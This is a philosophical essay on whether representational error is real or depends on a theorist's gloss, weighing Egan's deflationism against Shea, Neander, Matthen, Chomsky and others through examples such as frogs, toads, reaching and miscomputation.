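Shea selects the content by looking for a correlation that plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system performs its task function. The firing of the frog's cells correlates with small dark things, but this explains how frogs get fed only if we add that small dark things are usually nutritious. The correlation with nutritious flying objects explains it without that addition, so the cells represent nutritious flying objects. This method favors the simpler explanation, a preference Egan attributes to us rather than to the world, since flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all cause the cells to fire.

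In *Representation in Cognitive Science – Replies*, Shea defends the distinction with the case of a rat in a maze. The rat is at location L when it sees food some way off, and it takes an efficient route there. As it sets off, one of its place cells (brain cells that fire at particular locations) is firing. That firing correlates with being at L, but also with being where there is a little black dot on the floor and with seeing certain landmarks at certain angles. Setting off in that direction gets the rat to the food because it is at L, and the dot makes no difference. Being at L, unlike the presence of the dot, is therefore one of the causes of the food reinforcing the rat's behavior. Similarly, a fly's blackness does not help a frog survive. Shea compares this to an object tipping a set of scales because of its mass, even if heavier objects are usually also larger.

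This answers the objection as Egan put it. Her three causal claims are about what makes the cells fire, whereas Shea's test is about what made their firing useful. A colorless fly would have fed the frog just as well if caught, but a black pellet would not have. Preferring one explanation over the other therefore reflects a difference in causes, and firing in response to the pellet counts as a mistake whatever the theorist is interested in.

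The test does not settle every case, and Shea concedes that it may be unclear whether *fly* or *flying nutritious object* names the cause of the frog's survival. Eating the pellet is a mistake on either content, but eating a nutritious flying beetle is a mistake only if the content is *fly*, so there may be no fact about whether the beetle-eating frog has made a mistake. A realist can accept this, because some cases of error, such as the pellet, are still clear.

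Cases are more awkward when different kinds of history point to different outcomes. Shea describes a rat that learns to press a lever that sends electrical stimulation to the reward centers of its brain. Learning gives the rat a new task function, although pressing the lever is an evolutionary disadvantage and does nothing to keep the rat alive. If the rat goes to the lever and ignores its food, it succeeds by the standard that learning set and fails by the one that natural selection set. Shea accepts that an animal's functions may diverge in this way, and he thinks that representational explanation has less merit when they do. He could add that both standards are real and that nobody invented either. But the question of whether the rat went wrong still has no answer until someone specifies a standard, and Egan makes a similar point about the frog.

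Egan also argues that content adds nothing to the explanation of the robot's behavior. The robot reaches its charger by many different sequences of wheel movements, and Shea thinks that talk of representation captures what they have in common. Egan agrees that an explanation has to connect the robot's internal states with the distant charger, but she thinks that the correlation between δ and the distance to the charger already does this. She considers it merely convenient to add that δ *represents* the distance.

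Shea replies that correlations show at most how the robot produces an outcome, and that we need the history to explain why reaching the charger counts as a success and stopping at 8 meters does not. He is right, but the history also consists of causal facts, and Egan could include it in the theory proper without attributing content to anything. Shea anticipated this in the book, where he wrote that anyone who accepts all these facts and what they explain has conceded everything he needs, and that only the label "representation" remains in dispute. Egan denies that the dispute is verbal. She seems right where error is concerned, but this does not help her case. If the history singles out one condition, the state has an accuracy condition whether or not a theorist attributes one, and the deflationary view is false for that state.

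### The toad and the cardboard strip

Realists also have to agree on which part of the history matters. Dretske raised this difficulty in 1986 with a bacterium that contains a tiny magnet. In northern waters the magnet makes the bacterium swim toward magnetic north, which takes it down and away from oxygen that would kill it. A bar magnet near the water can draw the bacterium up to its death. The inner magnet has then misrepresented if its function is to indicate safe water, but not if its function is to indicate the direction of the surrounding magnetic field. Natural selection favored it for doing both, because bacteria reached safe water by following the field. Shea avoids the question by denying that the bacterium represents anything. The field turns it and it swims the way it is facing, and he thinks content would add nothing to this description.

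He cannot avoid the question in the same way for toads. In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, Karen Neander explains that a toad hunts elongated things that move lengthwise, as worms do. Such things make certain cells in its midbrain fire rapidly. A strip of cardboard moved lengthwise will also do this. A stunned cricket dragged sideways normally will not, although it may if the toad has brain damage.

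| What sets off the cells | If they represent food | If they represent something worm-like |
|---|---|---|
| A cardboard strip moving lengthwise | mistake | no mistake |
| A stunned cricket moving sideways, in a toad with brain damage | no mistake | mistake |

Neander defended the worm-like content, at greatest length in her 2017 book *A Mark of the Mental*. She understood the cells' function in terms of what they respond to. When a healthy toad snaps at cardboard, its cells have responded to the kind of thing they are supposed to respond to. According to Shea, Neander had argued earlier that a frog also makes no error when it snaps at a small black thing that is not a fly, because its detection mechanism has not malfunctioned.

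Shea disagrees. Suppose a toad moves to a place full of small dark things that are not food, snaps at them and starves. On Neander's account all its representations may be correct, so they do not explain why it is doing badly. Shea thinks functions can extend beyond the body and can fail because of the surroundings alone. He imagines a rainforest frog that lays its eggs in pools of water inside pitcher plants, which it finds by their look and smell. The frog would not fail if it laid its eggs in a pool somewhere else. Its success depends only on the water, so he takes it to represent water.

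So two realists who accept the same biology give opposite verdicts on the cardboard. A content pragmatist (Neander's term for someone with Egan's view) will see this as evidence for her side, because each verdict suits a different explanation, as in Egan's frog example.

Neander has a good reply, which is that only someone explaining a cognitive capacity, such as vision, has to say what the toad represents. An ecologist needs the concept of prey to describe what toads prey on, but doesn't have to attribute the content *prey* to the toad. A biologist can explain how toads get fed without attributing the content *food* to them, by saying that they recognize a certain shape and motion, which in their habitat often belongs to something edible. Further capacities don't produce rival contents. The same cells help the toad turn toward its target, so their firing may also represent roughly where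 the target is. The toad can then be right about what is there and wrong about where it is.

This shows that a difference in interests need not produce a conflict about error. But it removes the conflict over the cardboard only if theorists should assign contents solely to explain cognitive capacities, and Shea, who assigns them to explain behavior, does not accept that. Neander also suggests that if two methods supported different contents and were equally explanatory in the long run, the state would really have one content relative to the first method and another relative to the second. The snap at the cardboard would then really be correct relative to one method and really be a mistake relative to the other. This seems close to Egan's position, and in the online discussion of the paper Neander became unsure how far they disagreed.

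### One device, two jobs

Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, argues that deflationary accounts of representation face a dilemma. Either they fail to capture what scientists do, or they collapse into realism or into eliminativism, which would do away with representations altogether. Applied to error, the dilemma is that if calling a state mistaken helps to explain something, the mistake is real, and if it does not, scientists should stop calling the state mistaken. In the comments on Neander's paper, Egan resisted the second half because the gloss connects a theory with how people ordinarily see themselves. That is a reason to keep the description even if it explains nothing, so the dilemma works only if talk of content has no use other than explanation.

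Orlandi agrees with Ramsey that Egan makes too much of indeterminacy, but did not answer Egan's claim that several contents remain even when we know all the correlations. Shea's rat example provides an answer by showing that there is more to know than correlations. An investigator can find some of it by asking which of the correlated conditions affected whether the rat got fed.

Orlandi also objects to Egan's argument from duplicates. Egan argues that a state's content is not essential to it, because the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none, in another system. Orlandi replies that even if this is true, it does not follow that the state lacks a genuine content in its actual system. The two states may also not be of the same kind. If a state's function helps to determine its kind, a filter in the visual system and a mathematically identical filter in the auditory system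 have states of different kinds.

People decide whether a barometer serves as an altimeter. A realist needs a natural fact to determine the functions of Visua's and Twin Visua's mechanisms, and evolutionary history seems able to provide one. If Visua's ancestors survived because their states helped them find edges, and Twin Visua's because theirs helped them find shadows, then the two mechanisms have different functions even though they are physically alike. When a shadow triggers the state, Visua therefore makes a mistake and Twin Visua does not.

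Egan's invented property *edgedow*, which covers edges and shadows, is a harder test. Correlation alone cannot exclude it. Whatever the state *R* may be,

P(edge or shadow | *R*) ≥ P(edge | *R*),

so the wider content always fits at least as well. Causes may do better, because shadows never helped Visua's ancestors. Egan could answer that every edge is an edgedow, so edgedows helped them too. To resist this, the realist has to add that being an edge did the work and that being an edge-or-shadow did not. This is plausible, and other sciences make such judgments all the time. If aspirin cures a headache, nobody credits the property of being aspirin or chalk. But a realist who says this is relying on a view about which properties are causes, and biological history does not supply that view.

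### The light that looks like a sphere

The visual system processes Matthen's lighting effect just as it would a real sphere, which is an example of what he calls the Problem of Error. He solves it by looking at how people respond, and he describes evidence that would show whether the response is innate. Children in the Arctic, on the prairie and in a rain forest see different round things, which behave in different ways. If they all came to treat the same internal pattern as a sphere, even with little exposure to spheres, their experience would not explain the shared response.

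Matthen connects this with a distinction that the biologist Ernst Mayr drew between how a trait works and why it evolved. To understand migration, for example, we need to know how birds navigate and also what they gain by going. The mathematical content describes how we identify spheres by sight, and we compute that function because detecting spheres is useful. The second fact makes the lighting effect an error.

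In her reply to Matthen's published criticisms, Egan says that computational theories do not have to explain why an organism has the system it has. She also doubts that an evolutionary explanation would have to mention representation, any more than an explanation of why some creatures have compound eyes does. This exposes a gap in Matthen's argument. A history in which detecting spheres was useful gives the visual system a function, but turning that function into an accuracy condition requires a further principle, the one that teleosemantics defends.

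Egan says that computational theories are meant to explain intentionality, not posit it. She also says that conscious experiences can have content even if the unconscious states that produce them have none. A person may then mistake the light for a sphere although no state of her visual system is wrong. A realist can explain the person's error by the error of the visual state, but Egan has to explain it in some other way.

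Matthen only partly answers the charge that several functions fit the facts. People expect the thing they see on a slope to roll, as a sphere would but a patch of light would not. Their responses therefore favor *sphere* over *thing that looks like a sphere*, but not over other contents that would suit the same responses, such as *ball*.

### Errors that a system can detect

People who reach for the lighting effect grasp nothing and discover their mistake. Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist, thinks that representation requires this kind of ability to detect one's own errors. If only an outside observer could tell that a state was false, he argues, its falsity would make no difference to the system that had it. On his view, representing involves anticipating how an interaction with the world will go, and the system itself can register an error when the interaction goes differently.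 Krystyna Bielecka and Marcin Miłkowski make a related proposal. They hold that a representational mechanism includes a way of detecting and responding to conflicts between its own states, so it does not need to compare a state with the world from an external standpoint.

Shea's robot has no such capacity. When noise makes it stop at 8 meters, δ is 0, as it would be at the charger, and nothing inside the robot marks the difference. Suppose we add a sensor that checks for current whenever δ reaches 0 and makes the robot search nearby if there is none. The robot's failure to reach the charger now changes what it does next, whether or not anyone is watching. But the sensor gives the same signal when *r* is noisy and when someone has moved the charger, so the robot can register that something is wrong without registering which of its states is false.

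Human reaching corrects itself in a similar way. Shea describes experiments in which people wear goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees. At first they miss a target by nearly that much, but over a series of trials they learn to hit it. When they take the goggles off, they miss in the opposite direction. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, can still adjust a movement while making it but do not adapt to the goggles. Suppose a state of the reaching system could be false only if that system could learn from the miss. Then a healthy person's state would be false and a patient's would not, even if both missed by the same amount for the same reason. That requirement seems too strict. Bickhard's followers could require only that healthy systems of the same kind be able to detect such errors, but then what counts as healthy would depend on biological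 function again.

Error detection can also narrow the choice of content. A frog that learned to stop snapping at things that did not nourish it would leave pellets alone but keep eating beetles. Its corrections would then favor *frog food* over both *fly* and *small dark moving thing*, and so settle the case of the beetle, which evolutionary history left open. But the correcting signal also has several candidate contents. It may indicate nourishment or only some chemical in the gut that usually comes with nourishment, and snapping at a pellet coated with that chemical would be an error on the first reading but not on the second. Egan could also describe the process causally, as a signal failing to arrive and a connection weakening as a result. A thermostat compares two states and acts on the difference, which engineers call an error signal, but few people would conclude that a thermostat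 in a cold room has a false belief about the temperature.

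## Where the standard of correctness comes from

Chomsky thinks scientists should be as reluctant to attribute error to a visual system as most people are to attribute it to a thermostat. On his view, people who say that the system mistook a shadow for an edge are judging it by something they want from it. Realists answer that evolution or learning sets the standard independently of anyone's interests. Egan agrees with Chomsky that error has no place in the theory proper, but she thinks cognitive science still needs the notion.

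### Chomsky's case against error

Egan quotes Chomsky as saying that there is "no meaningful question" about the content of a frog's "representation of" a fly, or of the internal states of someone who sees a cube in an experiment. A person can experience a rotating cube because a real one is turning in front of her, because an experimenter flashes images at her very briefly, or because she imagines it. Chomsky treats the internal state the same way whatever produced it. A theorist may call it a "cube representation", but this only names a kind of state. Egan traces the idea to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A painting can likewise be a unicorn picture even though there are no unicorns. If "cube representation" is a label of this sort, the state has no accuracy condition, so it is not false when there is no cube.

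Chomsky also objects that words like "error" and "misperception" evaluate what they describe. He thinks they reflect our parochial interests, and he would leave them to "ethnoscience", the study of how people ordinarily make sense of the world. He claims that a theory of vision has no use for the notion of a mistake, but he doesn't think the interests behind it are trivial. He has said that we may learn more about how people think and act from history and novels than from science.

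Egan replies that without such notions Chomsky would lose sight of what his own theories are about. His linguistics describes a competence, and calling something a competence implies that people can do it well or badly. Suppose someone says "I scream" and a listener hears "ice cream". A theory that described only how sounds give rise to internal structures could cover both this listener and one who heard correctly, but we could not tell from it which of them had understood. It would therefore not explain how people understand speech. For this reason, Egan calls error indispensable even though it is not part of the theory proper.

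Chomsky accepts that the study of perception begins with informally described tasks, but he thinks it doesn't matter whether researchers find anything like them as the study proceeds. Egan allows a theory to abandon our ordinary categories, provided it explains why they seemed to apply. Her example is Copernican astronomy, which implies that no planet reverses its course but explains why some appear to.

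This seems a good defense of talking about error, but it leaves open whether error is real. If mistakes are like the backward motion of Mars, they are only an appearance. In the 2014 paper, Egan instead draws a comparison with biology. She says that biology also depends on human interests, since fundamental physics gives us no more reason to separate living from nonliving matter than to separate reasoning from mistakes. But our interests only lead us to study bacteria, which would be alive even if nobody cared. On Egan's account of the frog, interests also help to settle whether the frog made a mistake.

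Weeds are a better comparison. A dandelion is a weed in a lawn and a crop on a farm that sells salad leaves. Its roots and seeds are the same in both places, and a botanist can explain how it grows without calling it a weed. Nobody concludes from this that weeds don't exist. If frogs' errors are like this, they are real, but only relative to what someone wants to explain. The comparison works less well for the explainers themselves, because theorists can make mistakes as well as decide what counts as one, whereas gardeners only decide what counts as a weed.

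### Reasons and causes

Chirimuuta thinks Egan concedes too much to Chomsky, and quotes a passage from Egan's book that says eliminativists are in a sense right. In that passage, Egan writes that if science is to explain our cognitive capacities, notions such as representation and content will eventually drop out of the account.

Chirimuuta's argument uses Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between the space of causes, where we ask what produced a belief, and the space of reasons, where we ask whether the person was right to hold it. Scientists who explain cognition restrict themselves to causes, and Chirimuuta points out that they adopt this restriction before they begin. The absence of reasons and mistakes from their finished theory therefore does not show whether there are any. Similarly, someone who finds no driftwood with a metal detector should not conclude that the beach has none.

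Chirimuuta accepts Egan's deflationary account of how scientists talk about their models, but objects to extending it to the notions people apply to one another. Chirimuuta thinks science can neither support nor undermine those notions. Sellars held that nobody could fully analyze facts about knowledge into other kinds of facts. He compared the attempt to the "naturalistic fallacy" in ethics, the supposed mistake of defining goodness in nonmoral terms.

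Chirimuuta's argument is a strong objection to inferring that there are no errors because scientific explanations don't include them. But their absence isn't evidence that there are errors either, and the argument doesn't establish which creatures can be wrong. A man who thinks a shop closes at six can give his reason, look at the sign on the door and change his mind, but a frog can't do any of this. The argument therefore defends the man's mistake against Egan's deflation, but not the frog's.

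In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan denies that anyone has to choose between the scientific and everyday pictures of people. She says she rejects only a philosophical mixture of the two, which makes two assumptions. The first is that a theory of a cognitive capacity has to describe it in terms of content. The second is that everyday talk about beliefs is an early form of cognitive science, which already assumes, as Fodor did, that beliefs are relations to sentences inside the head.

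Egan also doubts that we can always separate reasons from causes in everyday life. If a woman says that her neighbor took an umbrella because he thought it would rain, she names a cause of his behavior and also shows that it was sensible. People also use such descriptions to train one another. If a child says she wants to stay dry and then runs out into the rain, adults will ask her to explain herself. Egan thinks that people who learn to meet rational standards in this way become easier to predict.

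### The student who watches the frog

People produce glosses, and they can be wrong, so one can ask what makes *their* errors count as errors. Mace and Roskies come close to this objection when they wonder whether a scientist could study the positing of a gloss and explain it pragmatically "without remainder".

Suppose a theorist assigns the content *fly* to a frog's visual state and asks a student to review recordings of the frog. In one, the frog swallows a pellet. The student takes the pellet for a fly and marks the frog's visual state as accurate. The frog and the student have both made a mistake. The frog's mistake depends on the theorist's gloss, but it is not obvious what the student's mistake depends on.

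In her précis, Egan says that mental states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss. If so, the student's state is false only relative to a gloss that someone, perhaps the theorist again, puts on it. To gloss the state, the theorist needs beliefs about the student, and these beliefs can also be false. If they are false only relative to a further gloss, someone has to supply that gloss too. This chain either goes on forever, loops back on itself, or ends with someone whose beliefs are true or false independently of any gloss. In the last case, content realism is true of at least one person.

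Some chains like this are harmless. We can check a ruler against a second, and the second against a third, but each had its length before anyone checked it. Egan can say that the student's internal states likewise have their causes and effects before anyone describes them. Those causes and effects are enough to explain why the student ticked the box, but they don't make the tick a mistake, because on Egan's view the states have no accuracy conditions until someone adds a gloss.

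The words in a gloss also have to mean something. "This state represents a fly" sets an accuracy condition only because "fly" means what it does. Egan relies on this in the 2020 chapter. The frog's biology doesn't settle whether its state represents a fly or a brief temporal stage of a fly, and she says that theorists prefer *fly* because they write in a public language used to talk about flies. But words have their meanings by convention, and conventions seem to depend on speakers' intentions and expectations of one another, which themselves have content.

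Egan has a reply to part of this. One of her conditions for a good theory of representation, taken from Ramsey, is that it should not presuppose capacities such as understanding. The theory proper meets this condition. The gloss is addressed to readers who understand it, but Egan doesn't use it to explain how the mechanism works.

This seems right as a defense of her explanation of how frogs catch flies. But in the 2025 book, Egan also says that the causal theory and the gloss together give us "full-blooded representation", and she calls the result a reconstruction of intentionality. The reconstruction starts from people whose words and thoughts already have accuracy conditions, which is a problem if it is supposed to show where those conditions come from.

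Conscious experience might end the regress. Terence Horgan and George Graham hold that conscious states have definite contents because of what it is like to be in them, and that these contents constrain the contents of all other mental states. If so, the student's conscious experience of a fly going into the frog's mouth could be false without any gloss. In 2014 Egan set aside their claim about conscious states and argued only that it would not settle the contents of unconscious ones. She can no longer use conscious experience to stop the regress because, according to the *Review of Egan F. Deflating Mental Representation*, she holds in her 2025 book that perceptual experiences are not inherently representational either.

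### Belief and temperature

The best source for Egan's answer is the 2025 book's chapter on everyday talk about beliefs, which Orlandi describes and quotes. Egan compares belief ascription to temperature measurement. When we say that water is at 20 °C, we use a number to pick out a physical property, but the property doesn't have every feature of the number. The number 40 is twice 20, but water at 40 °C is not twice as hot as water at 20 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 104 and 68.

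Egan thinks we use sentences to pick out beliefs in the same way. If we say that the student believes that the frog ate a fly, we mean that she has a "causal complex" which we specify with the sentence "the frog ate a fly". Nothing in her brain needs to have the sentence's structure of subject and verb. Egan calls commonsense psychology shallow because it includes no claim about how the brain realizes beliefs.

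The comparison explains well how a theorist can be wrong about what someone believes. Water has a temperature before anyone measures it, so a thermometer that reads 25 °C in water at 20 °C is wrong. Likewise, a theorist who says the student believes the frog ate a pellet is wrong, because a different belief made her mark the run as accurate. But the comparison doesn't explain how the student's own belief can be false, because water at 20 °C is not right or wrong about anything.

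A deflationist could fill this gap by saying that a belief is false when the sentence that specifies it is false. The frog did not eat a fly, so the student's belief that it did is false, and we can say so without finding a special relation between her brain and flies. This leaves open whether falsity belongs to the belief or only to the sentence. One possible test comes from measurement. Whether one cup of water is "twice as hot" as another depends on the scale, but whether it is "hotter" does not, since whatever is hotter in Celsius is also hotter in Fahrenheit. We therefore treat "hotter" as describing the water and not just our numbers.

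Orlandi asks what would count as a change of scale for belief. The most natural answer is a change of language. If a French colleague specifies the student's belief with a French sentence that means the same as the English one, that sentence is also false. The falsity survives the change of language, which suggests that the student's error is as real as a difference in temperature. But it survives only because a translation must keep the same meaning. If we could specify the same belief with sentences that differ in meaning, some of them might be true.

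This does seem to happen with some beliefs. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued that everyday ascriptions of belief are vague and vary with the context and the observer, partly because they depend on how similar the believer's outlook is to the describer's. He concluded that scientists should not classify mental states this way. Suppose a toddler calls every four-legged animal "dog", and says "dog" when she sees a cow. Her father says she believes the cow is a dog, which is false. A psychologist studying her vocabulary may say she believes it is a four-legged animal, which is true. The toddler's case is like the frog's, since the verdict depends on who gives it. The student's case is different because she can tell us what she means by "fly", and she will change her mark if someone shows her the pellet.

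Orlandi also asks why ascribing a belief in rain picks out the states that make people reach for umbrellas rather than the ones that make them laugh uncontrollably. A realist would answer that the believer is related to a representation of the fact that it is raining. Egan could answer that rain usually causes these states and that they usually lead people to reach for umbrellas. This explains why the sentence "it is raining" is useful for predicting what someone will do, but not why someone who believes it on a dry day is wrong, because correlations have no accuracy conditions.

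A more helpful part of Egan's account, as Orlandi reports it, is that people enforce commonsense psychology as well as using it. When the student marks a pellet as a fly, her colleagues correct her and she accepts the correction. Similarly, a chess player who moves a bishop straight ahead has made an illegal move, although nothing in the physics of the piece prevents it, and the players don't need an observer outside the game to tell them it is illegal. If people hold one another to standards in this way, the chain of glosses loops back on itself, because everyone is subject to correction by others.

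The majority can still be wrong. If everyone in a village believes a bridge will hold and it collapses under a truck, they were all wrong. Their practices determine what would make the belief true, but not whether the bridge holds.

It is less clear that such a loop can explain what error is. Suppose Egan describes correction in purely causal terms, for example by saying that people frown at certain statements, which then become rarer. That would not explain what makes a statement an error, since a community could frown just as regularly at true statements. If she says instead that people recognize one another's mistakes, she assumes what she set out to explain. Chirimuuta can accept this circularity, because on a Sellarsian view we should not expect to explain standards of reasoning in other terms. It is harder for Egan to accept, because she writes that a naturalistic theory must ultimately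 explain any intentional notions it relies on in non-intentional terms. She could accept that people are subject to standards that no causal theory explains, or she could let a history of learning supply the standards, as Shea does. In both cases, some of the errors people make would not depend on a gloss.

The regress is therefore a serious objection to deflating all error, but not to Egan's treatment of the frog or of Marr's filter. A theorist can consistently say that people are really wrong and that their visual systems are wrong only under a description. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* goes further. It defends the view that some forms of cognition involve no contentful representations, and argues that the deflationists' arguments, if they succeed, support that view.

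### Mistakes as evidence

Researchers can use an animal's mistakes as evidence before they know what its states represent, as Gallistel did with desert ants. Egan uses this point against Horgan and Graham, since Gallistel didn't need to know what it is like to be an ant.

Errors can help us choose between explanations that predict the same successes. Suppose an ant has found food 10 meters east and 5 meters north of its nest, and someone then moves the ant 3 meters farther east. It walks 10 meters west and 5 meters south, which leaves it 3 meters east of the nest. If the person moves it 6 meters, it misses by 6 meters. An ant that was following the smell of the nest would have got home from both places, so this ant must be using a record of how far it has gone and in which direction. Both explanations predict that the ant will get home if nobody moves it.

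The evidence here is distances in meters. A follower of Chomsky could avoid the word "miss" and record only where the ant stopped. But someone chose to measure its distance from the nest rather than from the nearest pebble, because he wanted to know how ants get home. A reader of Egan's précis argued that this kind of choice undermines her division between theory and gloss. He wrote that calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" already interprets it. Egan agreed that theorists use content to describe what they want to explain, but denied that the explanation has to use it too. This seems right. Someone who asks why milk has gone off is asking about something that matters to people who drink it, but the answer is about bacteria and acid.

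Mace and Roskies make a more specific argument, that researchers need content even to find the vehicles. A researcher may start by assuming that what matters is how often a cell fires, then decide that the timing matters, or that the vehicle is a whole population of cells. They accept that a finished theory could perhaps use only causal language, but they call it a "verbal maneuver" to exclude from the science a practice that scientists cannot do without.

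In an imaginary experiment, a monkey sees a light on its left or right and gets juice for looking toward it. A researcher finds a cell that fires strongly on "left" trials. When the monkey gets it right, the light and the eye movement are on the same side, so the firing correlates with both. But the monkey gets 10 trials out of 100 wrong, and on those the light and the movement are on opposite sides. The cell follows the light if it fires strongly on the error trials where the light is on the left, and the movement if it fires strongly on those where the monkey looks left.

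The researcher can carry out this experiment without assuming that the cell's activity is ever true or false, though she may well describe it as finding out what the cell represents. The experiment therefore supports Egan's answer to Mace and Roskies that such variables are not themselves contents. The researcher needs content only to say which state was wrong. If the cell follows the light and she takes it to represent where the light was, then the cell was accurate on all 10 of the failed trials, and the monkey's mistake arose somewhere else.

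Egan concludes that using content to discover a mechanism is different from needing it to explain one. A vision scientist may start with the idea that certain cells in the visual cortex represent edges, use it to find out which structures are involved and what activates them, and then revise it. The idea's usefulness doesn't make its content an essential property of those structures or a part of the theory. Similarly, doctors named Lyme disease after the Connecticut town where a cluster of cases drew attention to it, but they explain a patient's symptoms by a bacterium that ticks carry.

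Mace and Roskies also suspect that Egan's combination of real vehicles and pragmatic contents is unstable. If the explainer's interests determine the contents, they may also determine the vehicles, and then even the causal part of her account would depend on the explainer. Egan answers that she has separate reasons for each half of the view. The monkey experiment doesn't settle this, because the researcher assumed from the start that what mattered was the number of times the cell fired. But she can test that assumption. Egan requires that the system use a structure in performing the task, so the researcher could change the timing of the cell's firings without changing their number. If the monkey then looked the other way, the timing would matter whatever she took it to represent.

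## Miscalculation: errors in the mathematics itself

A mechanism can malfunction and return the wrong value for the function it computes. This differs from the case of a visual filter that responds to a shadow as it would to an edge, where the filter computes correctly. In a note to the 2014 paper, Egan says that mathematical content can also be false, because a malfunctioning device may misrepresent the output of its function. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Egan (2017) adds that describing a mechanism as subtracting credits it with a competence, which it can exercise well or badly. Her example is a hand that overshoots a cup because the motor system miscalculated how far the hand had to go, perhaps after too much alcohol.

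### One miss, two causes

According to Shadmehr and Wise's theory of reaching, the brain works out where the hand is from the joints and muscles, and where the target is from the retina and the positions of the eyes and head. It then subtracts the hand's location from the target's and turns the difference into joint rotations and muscle forces. If the hand is at (2, 1) and the cup is at (5, 5), the correct difference is again (3, 4).

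Suppose a fault adds 1 to the first component of every result. The subtraction now returns (4, 4), and the hand goes to (6, 5), one unit to the right of the cup. The brain does not correct this miss, even though on this theory it keeps recomputing the difference during a reach and moves the hand until the difference is zero. At (6, 5) the correct difference is (−1, 0), but the fault turns it into (0, 0), so the hand stops.

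Now suppose the fault is gone, but the person is wearing prism goggles that make the cup appear at (6, 5). She cannot see her hand, so the goggles do not affect where her brain locates it. Her brain computes (6, 5) − (2, 1) = (4, 4), and her hand again stops at (6, 5). The miss is the same, but this time the subtraction is correct, so the error is a failure of fit rather than a miscomputation like the earlier one.

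| Case | Cup appears at | Value returned | Correct value for those inputs | Hand ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reach | (5, 5) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | the cup |
| Faulty subtraction | (5, 5) | (4, 4) | (3, 4) | (6, 5) |
| Goggles | (6, 5) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (6, 5) |
| Faulty subtraction, with goggles that shift the cup the other way | (4, 5) | (3, 4) | (2, 4) | the cup |
| Spasm in the arm | (5, 5) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | somewhere else |

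When the fault cancels the effect of the goggles, the hand still reaches the cup even though the brain has miscalculated. Egan mentions the spasm as a different kind of malfunction, because the arm moves wrongly after the brain has calculated correctly.

A mathematical error is an error in the step from inputs to an output. It is a mistake to give 6 as the sum of 2 and 3, or (4, 4) as the difference between (5, 5) and (2, 1), but neither 6 nor (4, 4) is false in itself. If a theorist adds the gloss that the output represents how far the hand has to go, the output state is also false, in both the goggles case and the fault case.

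A miscalculation can explain a whole pattern of misses. In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, Marco Facchin points out that the more the computed vector exceeds the correct one, the further the hand overshoots, and that if the vector is too small, the hand stops short. He adds in a footnote that miscomputing the square root of 75 doesn't explain why someone failed to grasp a cup unless 75 is, say, an estimate of depth, and then it is unclear why we should deny that the brain represents depth. Egan can appeal here to the ecological component. The first number in the output normally correlates with how far to the right the hand has to go, and it drives the muscles accordingly. This connects a 4 that should have been a 3 with a miss to the right, without giving any state an accuracy condition about the cup.

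### Which function should it have computed?

Calling (4, 4) a wrong value assumes that the mechanism should have subtracted. Someone could say instead that the mechanism with the fault computes

*f*(target, hand) = target − hand + (1, 0),

and that (4, 4) is the correct value of this function. Egan says that a physical description of a mechanism does not support talk of correctness and mistakes, and that such talk depends on the mapping to a function. But there is a mapping to *f* as well as one to subtraction, so the existence of a mapping doesn't show that anything went wrong.

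Egan's definition of computing makes the problem worse, because it requires an adder always to go into the state for the sum. On a strict reading, a device that gives a single wrong sum never computed addition, so it cannot have miscomputed it. She avoids this in the 2017 chapter by treating the mapping as a description of the mechanism's normal operation. Alcohol can disrupt that operation in a brain, as water can in a calculator. We then need to know what makes an operation normal.

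There are infinitely many pairs of numbers to add, but even a working calculator with an eight-digit display shows an error sign for 99,999,999 + 1. It may be adding but have run out of digits, or it may be correctly computing a different function, one that matches addition up to a limit and has the error sign as its value beyond it. Egan accepts that "addition" idealizes what the calculator can do, but she thinks the description is literally true of it.

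In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke defined "quus" so that *x* quus *y* is *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. Suppose a machine has only received numbers below 57, and all its answers fit both addition and quus. For 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. If the machine displays 5, it could be a broken adder or a working quus machine. Opening the case may reveal a loose wire, but someone who wanted a quus machine could have left the wire loose on purpose. Kripke thought that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer meant it to do.

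Nobody designed the brain, so Egan needs another answer. She says that theorists start with functions they already understand and change the hypothesis if the evidence shows that the device computes something else. An unexpected value may therefore lead theorists to report a malfunction or to propose a different function. The best guide to choosing between these is their reason for attributing a function, which is to explain how people succeed at a task. Subtraction explains why people usually get hold of cups, whereas *f* would make them miss every time. On the worry that computing is trivial, Egan (2012) similarly says that we have to consider how a cognitive capacity uses the computation. On this reading, a mechanism should compute whatever function explains its usual success, and it miscomputes when it departs from that function.

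This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the standard for miscomputation less purely mathematical than it looked. Arithmetic determines the difference between (5, 5) and (2, 1), but whether a brain ought to be subtracting depends on the task, as part of the standard for misrepresentation does. Suppose someone is born with the fault, never adapts to it, and misses every cup by one unit all her life. She has no usual success that subtraction could explain, so on this account it is hard to say that her brain miscomputes. A realist who appeals to evolutionary history can say that it does, if her ancestors survived because their brains subtracted.

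How accurate a calculation must be may also depend on the task. No brain returns exactly (3, 4). If it returns (3.02, 3.97), it has miscomputed exact subtraction, and by that standard nearly every brain miscomputes on nearly every reach. A digital circuit avoids this problem because all the voltages in a range count as the same vehicle. But Shadmehr and Wise describe analog processes, so a theorist has to decide how much deviation to allow, perhaps based on the cup's width. The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, thinks that such idealization rules out realism about computation in neuroscience. Egan asked him in the comments whether brains are especially noisy, and whether on his view any physical system literally computes.

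### AND, OR and the moving arm

Shagrir's gate computes OR if high voltage stands for "true" and AND if low voltage does. He connects it to pressure sensors and a mechanical arm. In one arrangement, high voltage goes with pressure, and the arm moves when there is pressure on its left side, its right side or both. In the other, low voltage goes with pressure, and the arm moves only when there is pressure on both sides. The gate responds to voltages in the same way each time, but Shagrir argues that OR explains the arm's movement in the first arrangement and AND explains it in the second, because the voltages represent different things. If he is right, and if such content belongs to a gloss, then the function a system computes depends partly on the gloss, and so does whether the system has miscomputed.

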